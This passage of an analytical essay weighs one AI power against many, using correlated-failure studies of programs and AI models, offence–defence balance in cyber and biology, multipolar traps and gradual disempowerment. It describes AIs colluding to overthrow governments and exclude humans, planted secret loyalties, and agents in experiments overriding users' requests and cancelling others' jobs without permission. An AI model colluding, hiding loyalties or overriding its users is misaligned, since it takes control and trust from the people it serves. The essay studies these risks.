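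The note offers these suggestions tentatively and does not claim they are best all things considered. Their main weakness is enforcement. If all the computers were on American soil, the United States could ignore a vote it had lost. Its partners would have some leverage while the project needed their chips and machinery, but much less once the project's AI could replace them.

### One order without a single ruler

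In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from two extremes. Under *anarchy*, nobody can stop armed groups from attacking one another, and under *hierarchy*, an unchecked authority can attack everyone beneath it. Republics try to avoid both by binding powers together with mutual restraints, so that order can hold without anybody being in full control. Deudney calls this arrangement *negarchy*.

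Deudney's main example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war and treaties separately, so they did not arm against one another as European countries did. But they kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and the branches of the federal government could block one another. Deudney argues that this order could keep the peace among the states without dominating them.

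He thinks the area such an order must cover depends on how far weapons can reach. Since nuclear missiles can cross the world in half an hour, he wants states to restrain one another globally, especially through arms control, but he does not think this requires a world state. He also worries that nuclear weapons concentrate power inside countries, because a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to use them and no time to ask for anyone's consent.

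The American example has obvious flaws. By 1860, nearly four million enslaved people had no say in the union, and it broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Its restraints also relied on militias that had some chance against the federal army, but citizens with rifles would have little chance against a large force of autonomous weapons. In a similar order for AI, each member would need to control something the others could not quickly replace, such as part of the computing power or one of several keys needed to change the AI's instructions.

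## Whether failures are independent

Several powers are much safer than one only if they don't all fail together. In the beta-factor model described earlier, the advantage shrinks quickly when failures share a cause. But engineers chose the model's usual values for equipment, and nobody has measured how often rival governments or superintelligent AIs would fail at once. The closest evidence comes from software, where researchers can have many people or AI models attempt the same task separately and count how often they go wrong on the same inputs.

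### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, a way to protect critical software from programmers' mistakes. Separate teams would each write a version of a program, and the computer would run every version and follow the majority. Engineers soon used simpler forms of the idea. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if the programs' outputs differed.

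The classic test of whether such programs fail independently comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write software for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

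Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed at once on two of them. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together only about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Using programs from two universities gave little protection, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all affected programs from both.

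Some of these faults came from gaps in the students' geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, which puts the chosen point in the middle, or zero, which puts it at one end. More than one student forgot that the angle could be zero.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported a failure rate. A group led by a NASA researcher and including one of the critics had reached the same conclusion as the experiment, using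 20 other programs.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

The simplest explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a tricky input, and that no program ever fails on an ordinary one. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Even if their programmers never communicated, the two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

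More generally, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, and let *p* be the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is *p*² + Var(θ), where Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. They fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, credits this theory to work published in 1985, shortly before the full account of the experiment.

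Governments can also fail together when they face the same difficulties. Between the two world wars, dictatorship replaced democracy in Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain, Portugal, Poland and several other European countries. These countries had separate constitutions, but many had been through the same war and economic crises, and their would-be dictators copied one another.

Later refinements of the theory are more encouraging for advocates of dividing power. Two groups that use different methods may find different inputs hard, and can then fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Bishop found examples in a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. For some pairs of faults, one program could only go wrong by giving a 1 when the correct answer was 0, and the other only by giving a 0 when it was 1, so they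 were never wrong at the same time.

Madison's rival officials might work in a similar way. A government that tends to play down a danger and a rival that tends to exaggerate it won't often make the same mistake. But this helps only where their interests are opposed. In the reactor project, every team had to follow the same specification, and its gaps and ambiguities caused all the faults in the finished programs. Similarly, two governments that both believe a lethal technology is safe will approve it even if they dislike each other.

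### What voting still gained

Redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are not independent. Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while groups of three programs that voted failed on about 40, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about 1.5 tests in a million.

Other experiments have had very different results. Bishop reports that in NASA's experiment, voting in threes cut the failure rate by a factor of only four. In a later one on aircraft flight control, it cut the rate by a factor of 13, or 58 counting the voting system's ability to correct errors. The flight-control teams had a better process for clearing up ambiguities in the specification, and their programs went through much more testing, which left fewer shared faults. People can therefore change how dependent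 failures are, at least when they know what to look for.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to agents from five product lines, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs contained the same mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

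Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of all the failures by single programs, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst group of three failed only 419 times. But because so many programs shared the circle mistake, nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs. Powers that vote could probably also restrain one unusually bad member much more easily than they could correct a mistake that most of them had made.

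A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. Twelve models attempted 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When one model wrote all the versions, the gain was less than 30% of what it could have been. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model.

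### How alike AI models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

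Kim and colleagues found that two models made the same mistakes more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Even after allowing for those factors, more accurate models had more mistakes in common. One pair, from Google and the smaller company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

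Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training make models more alike. If the trend continues, the AIs with the most power will also have the least independent failures.

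One way to summarise such results is to estimate how many independent votes a group of models is worth. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of ρ, the answer is roughly *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read a thousand pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

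All nine models were wrong on 51 of the thousand pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect that on fewer than one. As a group they were right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had given it, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings that the models share. But by the same measure, human judges were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across Kohli's three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Handing decisions from people to AI could therefore make separate institutions less independent, even if every institution bought a different model.

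The newest measurements suggest that using models from different makers makes shared failures only slightly less likely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether 15 open-weight models could tell false claims from true ones, partly by reading the models' internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet the chance that both would accept a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because the models' individual error rates mattered about as much as their similarity.

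Correlations between pairs can also miss the risk that everyone fails at once. Suppose that three holders each fail half the time, and that any two of them fail independently of each other. If all three were fully independent, they would fail together an eighth of the time. But if the number of failures is always odd, all three fail together a quarter of the time, and if it is always even, they never do. The correlations between pairs are zero in every case.

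Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that real models tend to all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard calculation from those correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the official answers would look the same as every model failing. Still, if safety depends on at least one of many AIs being right, the pairwise correlations probably make the arrangement look safer than it is.

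### How low the correlation must be

Gorbett and colleagues use a formula that shows what these correlations would mean for powers. If two holders each fail with chance *p* and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with chance *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For a 10% chance of failure each, this gives:

| Correlation | Chance that both fail | Improvement on one holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 times |
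| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 times |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% | 3.0 times |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 10% | None |

A second holder at least halves the risk if the correlation is below about 0.44, and most of the correlations measured between AI models are. Cutting the risk to a fifth requires a correlation of about 0.1. At that correlation, nine voters are worth five independent ones.

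However reliable each holder is, adding a second can reduce the risk of failure by a factor of at most 1/ρ, which is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.36. When failures are rare, ρ nearly equals β in the beta-factor model. The checklist for industrial equipment allowed values of β up to 0.1, so failures of AI models from different families appear to be more than twice as dependent as those of the worst devices it covers.

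Whether a modest improvement is worth having depends on how much risk of destruction the second power adds. In the earlier example, each power had a 10% chance of turning tyrannical, and each could also destroy the world alone. If each power has a 1% chance of destroying the world, adding a second lowers the total risk as long as the correlation between the two tyrannies is below about 0.9. The correlation has to be below 0.47 if that chance is 5%, and below 0.25 if it is 7%. The correlation between models from different families is slightly above 0.25. Dependence can therefore defeat the case for a second power when many technologies can end the world, but not when few can.

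These calculations use numbers from quizzes and programming problems, and a wrong answer in geometry is very different from an attempt to seize power. Such attempts could be less correlated than wrong answers if developers give their AIs different values, or much more correlated if developers all rely on one alignment method that stops working at the same level of capability. No experiment has settled this, because the experiment would require several AIs capable of taking power.

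### What rival powers share

Models are likely to be similar for several reasons, which can lead to different kinds of shared failure. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can pick up the same false beliefs. They also use similar methods. Cotra worries that the AI systems of rival armies will have gone through broadly similar training, and that this training could easily reward undermining human control. All of these systems might then have bad aims for the same reason.

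Copying links models' failures even more closely. A developer can train a new model on the answers of a rival's model, and the new model may learn the rival's mistakes along with its skills. Someone who steals a model gets all its faults, including any secret loyalty planted in it. If one government steals such a model from another, whoever planted the loyalty gains a foothold in both governments, even though the theft may seem to spread power between them.

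Most developers also depend on the same few chip makers and cloud companies. A shortage or a broken data centre would probably just make their systems stop, which is a much milder failure than tyranny. This dependence becomes dangerous if people rely on those systems for defence, or if someone can tamper with the chips or the cloud software rather than just cut off access.

The computer outage of 19 July 2024 shows how a shared supplier can bring down thousands of separate organisations. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate.

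Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, so some organisations took days to recover. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the damage was great because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that others relied on. Competing airlines had separate staff and computers, but this did not help those that had all installed Falcon. A backup computer was useless if it ran the same software as the main one. Macs and Linux computers kept working because the faulty update was only for Windows.

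Customers had installed Falcon, the software that caused the failure, to protect themselves, and had given it deep access to their machines so that attackers couldn't switch it off. The same could happen with AI if every hospital, bank and army came to depend on one leading model to defend it against other models. Releasing updates to a few customers at a time, as CrowdStrike promised to do afterwards, would catch many accidental faults. It would help less against a saboteur, who could design an update to work normally until everyone had installed it.

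### When many AIs act as one

So far the powers have failed together unintentionally, but they could also do so on purpose. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked on Twitter for the best arguments against a future in which strong AI is widely available and a balance of power between AIs keeps the law in force. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences could make binding deals or jointly build systems that they all trusted. They would form "a natural coalition that excludes mammals", and people would have no part in the balance of power among them.

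Such deals could rely on the programs mentioned earlier that read each other's code before they cooperate. If these programs can let governments escape an arms race, they might also let the governments' AIs agree to get rid of both governments.

D'Angelo compared the AIs to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that all the lawyers in the world could not casually exterminate everybody else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could, since it would make their own lives worse and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed about lawyers, but said that building even one AI with such values is the alignment problem. He added that without one, a coalition of AIs would have no reason to protect people.

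They also disagreed about why AIs would kill anyone. Yudkowsky argued that AIs might do so to stop people from building competing superintelligences, or because they wanted to use the Earth's matter or cool their machines with its oceans. D'Angelo replied that such powerful AIs could easily stop people from building rivals without killing them. This might save lives, but people would still permanently lose control of their future if the AIs prevented them from doing anything important.

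One objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that the AIs may want different things. They would have to agree on how to divide what they took, and each might fear that the others would turn on it next. But different goals don't rule out a bargain. The two military AIs that Cotra imagines turning on their governments wouldn't need to share a goal. Human allies often have different goals. Britain and the Soviet Union wanted very different worlds in 1941, but both wanted to defeat Germany.

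The difficulty of checking promises is a stronger obstacle to collusion, at least at first. Today's models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program, so one AI could not confirm another's honesty just by inspecting it. It would also need to know that the code it was shown was the code running, and that the other AI's developer would not retrain it next month. People could make trust harder to establish by limiting private communication between AIs and by sending them false offers of conspiracy, so that they never knew whether a real offer was a trap. Researchers have already seen AI systems collude in experiments, but a deal strong enough to overthrow governments would require far more trust. Superintelligences might, however, be much better than people at establishing it.

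Some AIs might also side with humans. Plotters have to approach other AIs before they can rely on them, and any AI they approach could report them, perhaps for the sort of reward that Brin proposes. In the earlier example of nine AIs, each with an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all nine are misaligned is about one in two million. The plotters would therefore almost certainly have to hide their plan from at least one AI that cared about people. But if all nine developers use the same alignment method, and there is a 5% chance that it fails for every AI at once, there is at least a 5% chance that no AI will report the plot.

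## Whether one failure, or none, can ruin a world of many powers

Having many powers that fail independently makes the world safer only if it takes several failures to cause a catastrophe. A single attacker might be enough to cause one. Competition might also ruin everyone even if each power does roughly what its own people want.

### When one attacker is enough

The danger from a lone attacker depends largely on the *offence–defence balance*, or how much easier it is to do harm with a technology than to prevent it. Suppose *n* actors each have a chance *q* of attempting an attack that could end civilisation, and defenders stop a share *s* of the attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *s*))ⁿ.

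If each of a hundred actors has a 1% chance of attempting an attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% without any defence. It falls to 9.5% if defenders stop nine attempts in ten, and to 1% if they stop 99 in a hundred. With a million actors, defenders could let through only one attempt in a million to keep the risk at 1%. A defence that works well enough against a hundred governments may therefore be far too weak once everybody has the weapon.

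Unlike bombs, viruses and some malicious programs can keep spreading after their release, so the damage also depends on how fast they spread and how soon a defence arrives. If the harm doubles every six days and a defence takes thirty days, the harm grows 32-fold before the defence arrives. If it doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold.

The balance also depends on who gets a new technology first. If defenders get it first and act quickly enough, they can fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

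### Cyberattack

AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers, and the improvement has sped up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months, and described the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

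Anthropic tried to get Mythos Preview to defenders first. In April 2026, it kept the model from the public and gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page calls this a "head start", meant to let the partners find and repair flaws in their software before somebody else built a model that could exploit them. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many rivals to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, and hoped that defenders would eventually gain a permanent advantage.

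The flaws proved easier to find than to fix. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks. Anthropic also scanned over a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By then it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Business customers used a weaker public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

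Anthropic estimated that its open-source scan had uncovered nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If maintainers fixed half of the remaining flaws every month, a five-month head start would leave about 120. This would make attacks much harder but wouldn't prevent them, and users would still have to install the fixes.

The head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model that nobody supervises. Open-weight models matter because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't recall them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months for the best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos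 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, did as well on three new tests as Mythos, which Anthropic had finished by June.

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, but only four to six on public ones. The longer figure may be more accurate, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, but either lag gives defenders less than a year.

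Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview less than half a year after Project Glasswing began. Earlier in the autumn, he had written that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had become public in April. "Black October" followed, with a rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software and more reports of hacking. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. Security teams are under strain, but public infrastructure has kept working, and he notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in a harmful attack.

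A published fix can help attackers because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them.

So far, attackers with capable models seem able to cause expensive trouble but not collapse. That is reassuring about models at the level of Mythos Preview, but it is much weaker evidence about stronger ones. Software also has an advantage that other targets lack, because developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release a program. Anthropic therefore expects software to become far safer in the long run, after a dangerous transition.

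### Biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that, in chemistry and biology, models now do better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. They first matched the experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and have since exceeded them by up to 60%.

These results measure knowledge and advice. They don't show that a beginner with a model could make a dangerous disease, which would also take materials, equipment and practical skill. But the advice could greatly help somebody who already had some of these, and AISI found that models are increasingly able to help people during laboratory work.

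Defence is much slower in biology than in computing, where companies can send out a software update overnight. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020 and designed vaccines within days, but Western regulators didn't authorise one until December. By the end of the year, countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths. AI might shorten the design and testing of a vaccine, but factories would still have to produce billions of doses and health workers would have to give them.

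The same head start therefore helps less here. AISI puts the general gap between open and private models at four to eight months. In that time, a software company can repair many of its flaws, but no government could fit most of its buildings with virus-removing air filters, one of the defences Buterin's strategy favours. Defenders would have to begin years before a dangerous model became public, and holding back the model gives them only a little of that time.

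Evidence about cyberattacks may thus be a poor guide to biological risks. Most hacking victims can restore their systems from backups, but an epidemic kills people and spreads further each day the response is delayed.

### Must defence win everywhere?

In 2026, Seth Herd and a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, published a debate about whether powerful AI would be safer in a few hands or in many. They still disagreed after about ten rounds of revising their statements in response to each other.

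Herd agreed with a reader who described distributing power widely as a bet that defence will win against every world-ending weapon individuals could ever build. Suppose there are ten kinds of weapon, and each has an independent 95% chance of favouring the defender. The chance that defence wins against all ten is only about 60%, and losing to just one could be enough to kill everyone. The vulnerable world hypothesis rests on similar reasoning.

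cousin_it replies that the power needed to threaten the world keeps rising, because the world's defences improve with the same technology. If someone makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI may find a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a security agency's AI can stop a cyberattack launched from a home computer. Preparations for larger weapons, such as nuclear bombs, would be easier for a big power with a big AI to notice. cousin_it expects small AIs to be useful mainly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful.

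Herd's reader thought that weapons of mass destruction become easier to build as technology advances. cousin_it answered that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons even now, and that powerful countries could always kill enormous numbers of people, as the Mongols did. No private group has built a nuclear bomb in more than eighty years, but a virus, unlike a bomb, can be made without rare materials that governments can guard.

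cousin_it concedes that somebody might invent a device that could destroy everything from a basement, and can only hope that stronger AIs elsewhere would think of it first and prevent it. cousin_it considers the harm from unaccountable rulers much more certain than the harm from such a weapon. This is a reason to accept some risk of catastrophe, though it doesn't show that the risk is small.

The reply also relies on defenders being stronger than attackers. In cousin_it's examples, the police and the security agency have better AI than the person in the basement, so ordinary people have useful AI but larger institutions can still overrule them. Such a world could have many powers at the top, but not everyone in it would be equally strong. A cure also protects people only if it reaches them before the disease does, and present evidence suggests this is much less likely than a software update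 arriving in time.

Like Herd, cousin_it would prefer that nobody build such powerful AI, or that it act on good values instead of obeying particular people.

### When everyone hurries

A world of many powers can also come to harm without an attacker. An arms race is an example of a *multipolar trap*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Imagine two AI developers, A and B, competing for a market worth 100. If they work at the same pace, each gets half. If only one hurries, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. But each developer that hurries also creates a separate 10% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. Their average gains are:

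| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 9, B gets 81 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 81, B gets 9 | A gets 40.5, B gets 40.5 |

A does better by hurrying whether B is careful (81 instead of 50) or hurries too (40.5 instead of 9). B faces the same choice, so both hurry. Each then gets 40.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both were careful, and the chance of an accident is 19% instead of zero. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, nobody has misjudged anything.

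The trap depends on how much the developers care about the accident. In the table, they lose only the market if there is an accident. If each developer counted the accident as an additional loss of more than 350, being careful would be the better choice whatever the other did. The end of civilisation is surely worse than losing three and a half times the value of the market, so two developers who agreed on the danger and took it seriously would have good reason to slow down.

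Real developers may disagree about the harm. If they believe that hurrying carries a 1% risk, the loss has to be more than ten times as large before caution is worthwhile. A developer may also think that its rival would be more reckless with the technology, or that the accident will mostly hurt other people. The trap is therefore most dangerous when developers dispute the harm or when it falls on outsiders.

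### Extinction with no single culprit

Andrew Critch applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, the "Production Web", several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms without it fall behind because they make decisions more slowly. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous severance pay.

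At first, people are delighted. The companies sell them cheap goods, so it's hard to persuade a court that anyone has suffered harm. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their boards are unsure whether the companies still serve humanity or only appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' factories and can't shut them down. The factories gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

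Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to stop one member from going.

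Such a process can also be fast. Two countries might each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and threaten to answer any attack with total destruction. If one system reports an attack that hasn't happened, the resulting war could kill everyone. The machines might retaliate automatically, or people might retaliate because they believe the report. Better sensors would make false alarms rarer, but a false alarm can lead to extinction because of the mutual threat.

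These stories involve more individual failure than they first seem to. A sensor malfunctions in the war story, and the companies in the Production Web pursue goals that nobody fully understands, so their AI is arguably misaligned. An automated company with well-aligned AI could trade just as quickly and still use its profits as its shareholders wished, so solving alignment might prevent the harm in that story, at least for people who own shares. Critch wants both AIs that care whether people survive and less competitive pressure, and regards them as complementary.

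He doesn't claim that a single ruler would be safe. One powerful agent could also cover the Earth with factories, but he thinks competition makes this more likely, because it rewards whoever produces fastest.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower danger that could arise even if every AI did exactly what its users asked. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because voters and customers demand it, and partly because these institutions need human labour, a need AI could remove.

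In the American economy, about 60% of income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make things for people. Growth might continue, but a growing share of it would go into things like computing facilities that serve other machines.

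States need taxpayers, skilled workers and willing recruits, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped produce public education and wider political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position, especially if it had also automated its police and army.

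Competition makes the change hard to refuse. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. A country that keeps people in charge of its army or economy may fall behind a rival. People can lose their influence without anyone wanting that to happen, because each organisation is trying to keep up with the others.

A healthy government might fail to restrain the economy, and a healthy economy might fail to restrain the government. Companies, for example, can use their wealth to lobby governments and shape public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everybody an income, people stop relying on employers but become heavily dependent on the state at a time when it no longer needs them.

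Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say over the world's future. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get even necessities, because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

Oil states support the mechanism but also show that it isn't inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries after earning enormous sums from oil since the 1970s. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. These examples are only partly reassuring, because even Norway's government still depends on citizens to serve in the police and the army.

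People can delegate work to machines without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a loss of influence becomes an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. People can recover as long as they can still make the important decisions, replace the systems and revise the arrangement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better at some essential jobs, institutions would continue to need them.

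### One agent each, or one for all

Researchers can test a small part of this argument by letting AI agents compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent, the coordinator, served all the users. The comparison used up to five leading models and 77 scenarios in which users shared something scarce.

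There were four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and programmers tried to get their repairs into a software release before a deadline. Urgent patients sought appointments at a clinic that was already full, where someone else's routine visit had to move. In the last setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. For Claude Opus 5, the averages in the first three were:

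| Setting | What counts as success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of the repairs included, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and the other patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as separate agents that could message each other did. Without messages, the separate agents achieved only 7% of the possible value in the computing setting and rarely honoured the request in the bookings.

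As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models repeatedly cancelled or shrank each other's jobs without permission. In the group bookings, an agent often completed the order before reading a message it had already received. In most of these groups, at least one agent overrode somebody's request, and in more than half of the Claude groups, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person.

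The gap was much larger when no agent started with all the facts. When clinic patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate agents running GPT-5.6-terra did almost as well as the coordinator, with 89.6% against 89.9%. When the facts were spread over several calls, separate agents running the related model GPT-5.6-sol scored 57%, against 93% for the coordinator.

The experiment measured coordination but did not test the main reason for fearing a single authority. The coordinator had no ambitions of its own and received everyone's requests directly, whereas a real ruler might favour some people or never hear from others. Paliskara and colleagues wrote the simulated scenarios with AI's help. They also relied on an AI to judge whether agents had consented or invented facts, and did not check its judgements against people's.

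Better rules often closed the gap between groups of agents and a single coordinator. Clearer instructions raised the clinic groups' success with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities also outperformed the coordinator, whether or not they had a leader. In the computing budget setting, adding a leader helped groups of every size. Groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when their leader was instructed to put the most valuable work first, even though each user kept a separate agent. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be there to supply a leader or instructions when people's agents simply encounter each other.

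Sometimes an even lighter intervention is enough, such as having someone number the agents without putting anyone in command. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.25 with the model Sol, and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving them all the same number made Sol's groups worse and hardly helped Gemini's, so the different numbers helped by telling the agents apart. They made no difference with a third model, Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice regardless.

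### Restraining competition without a ruler

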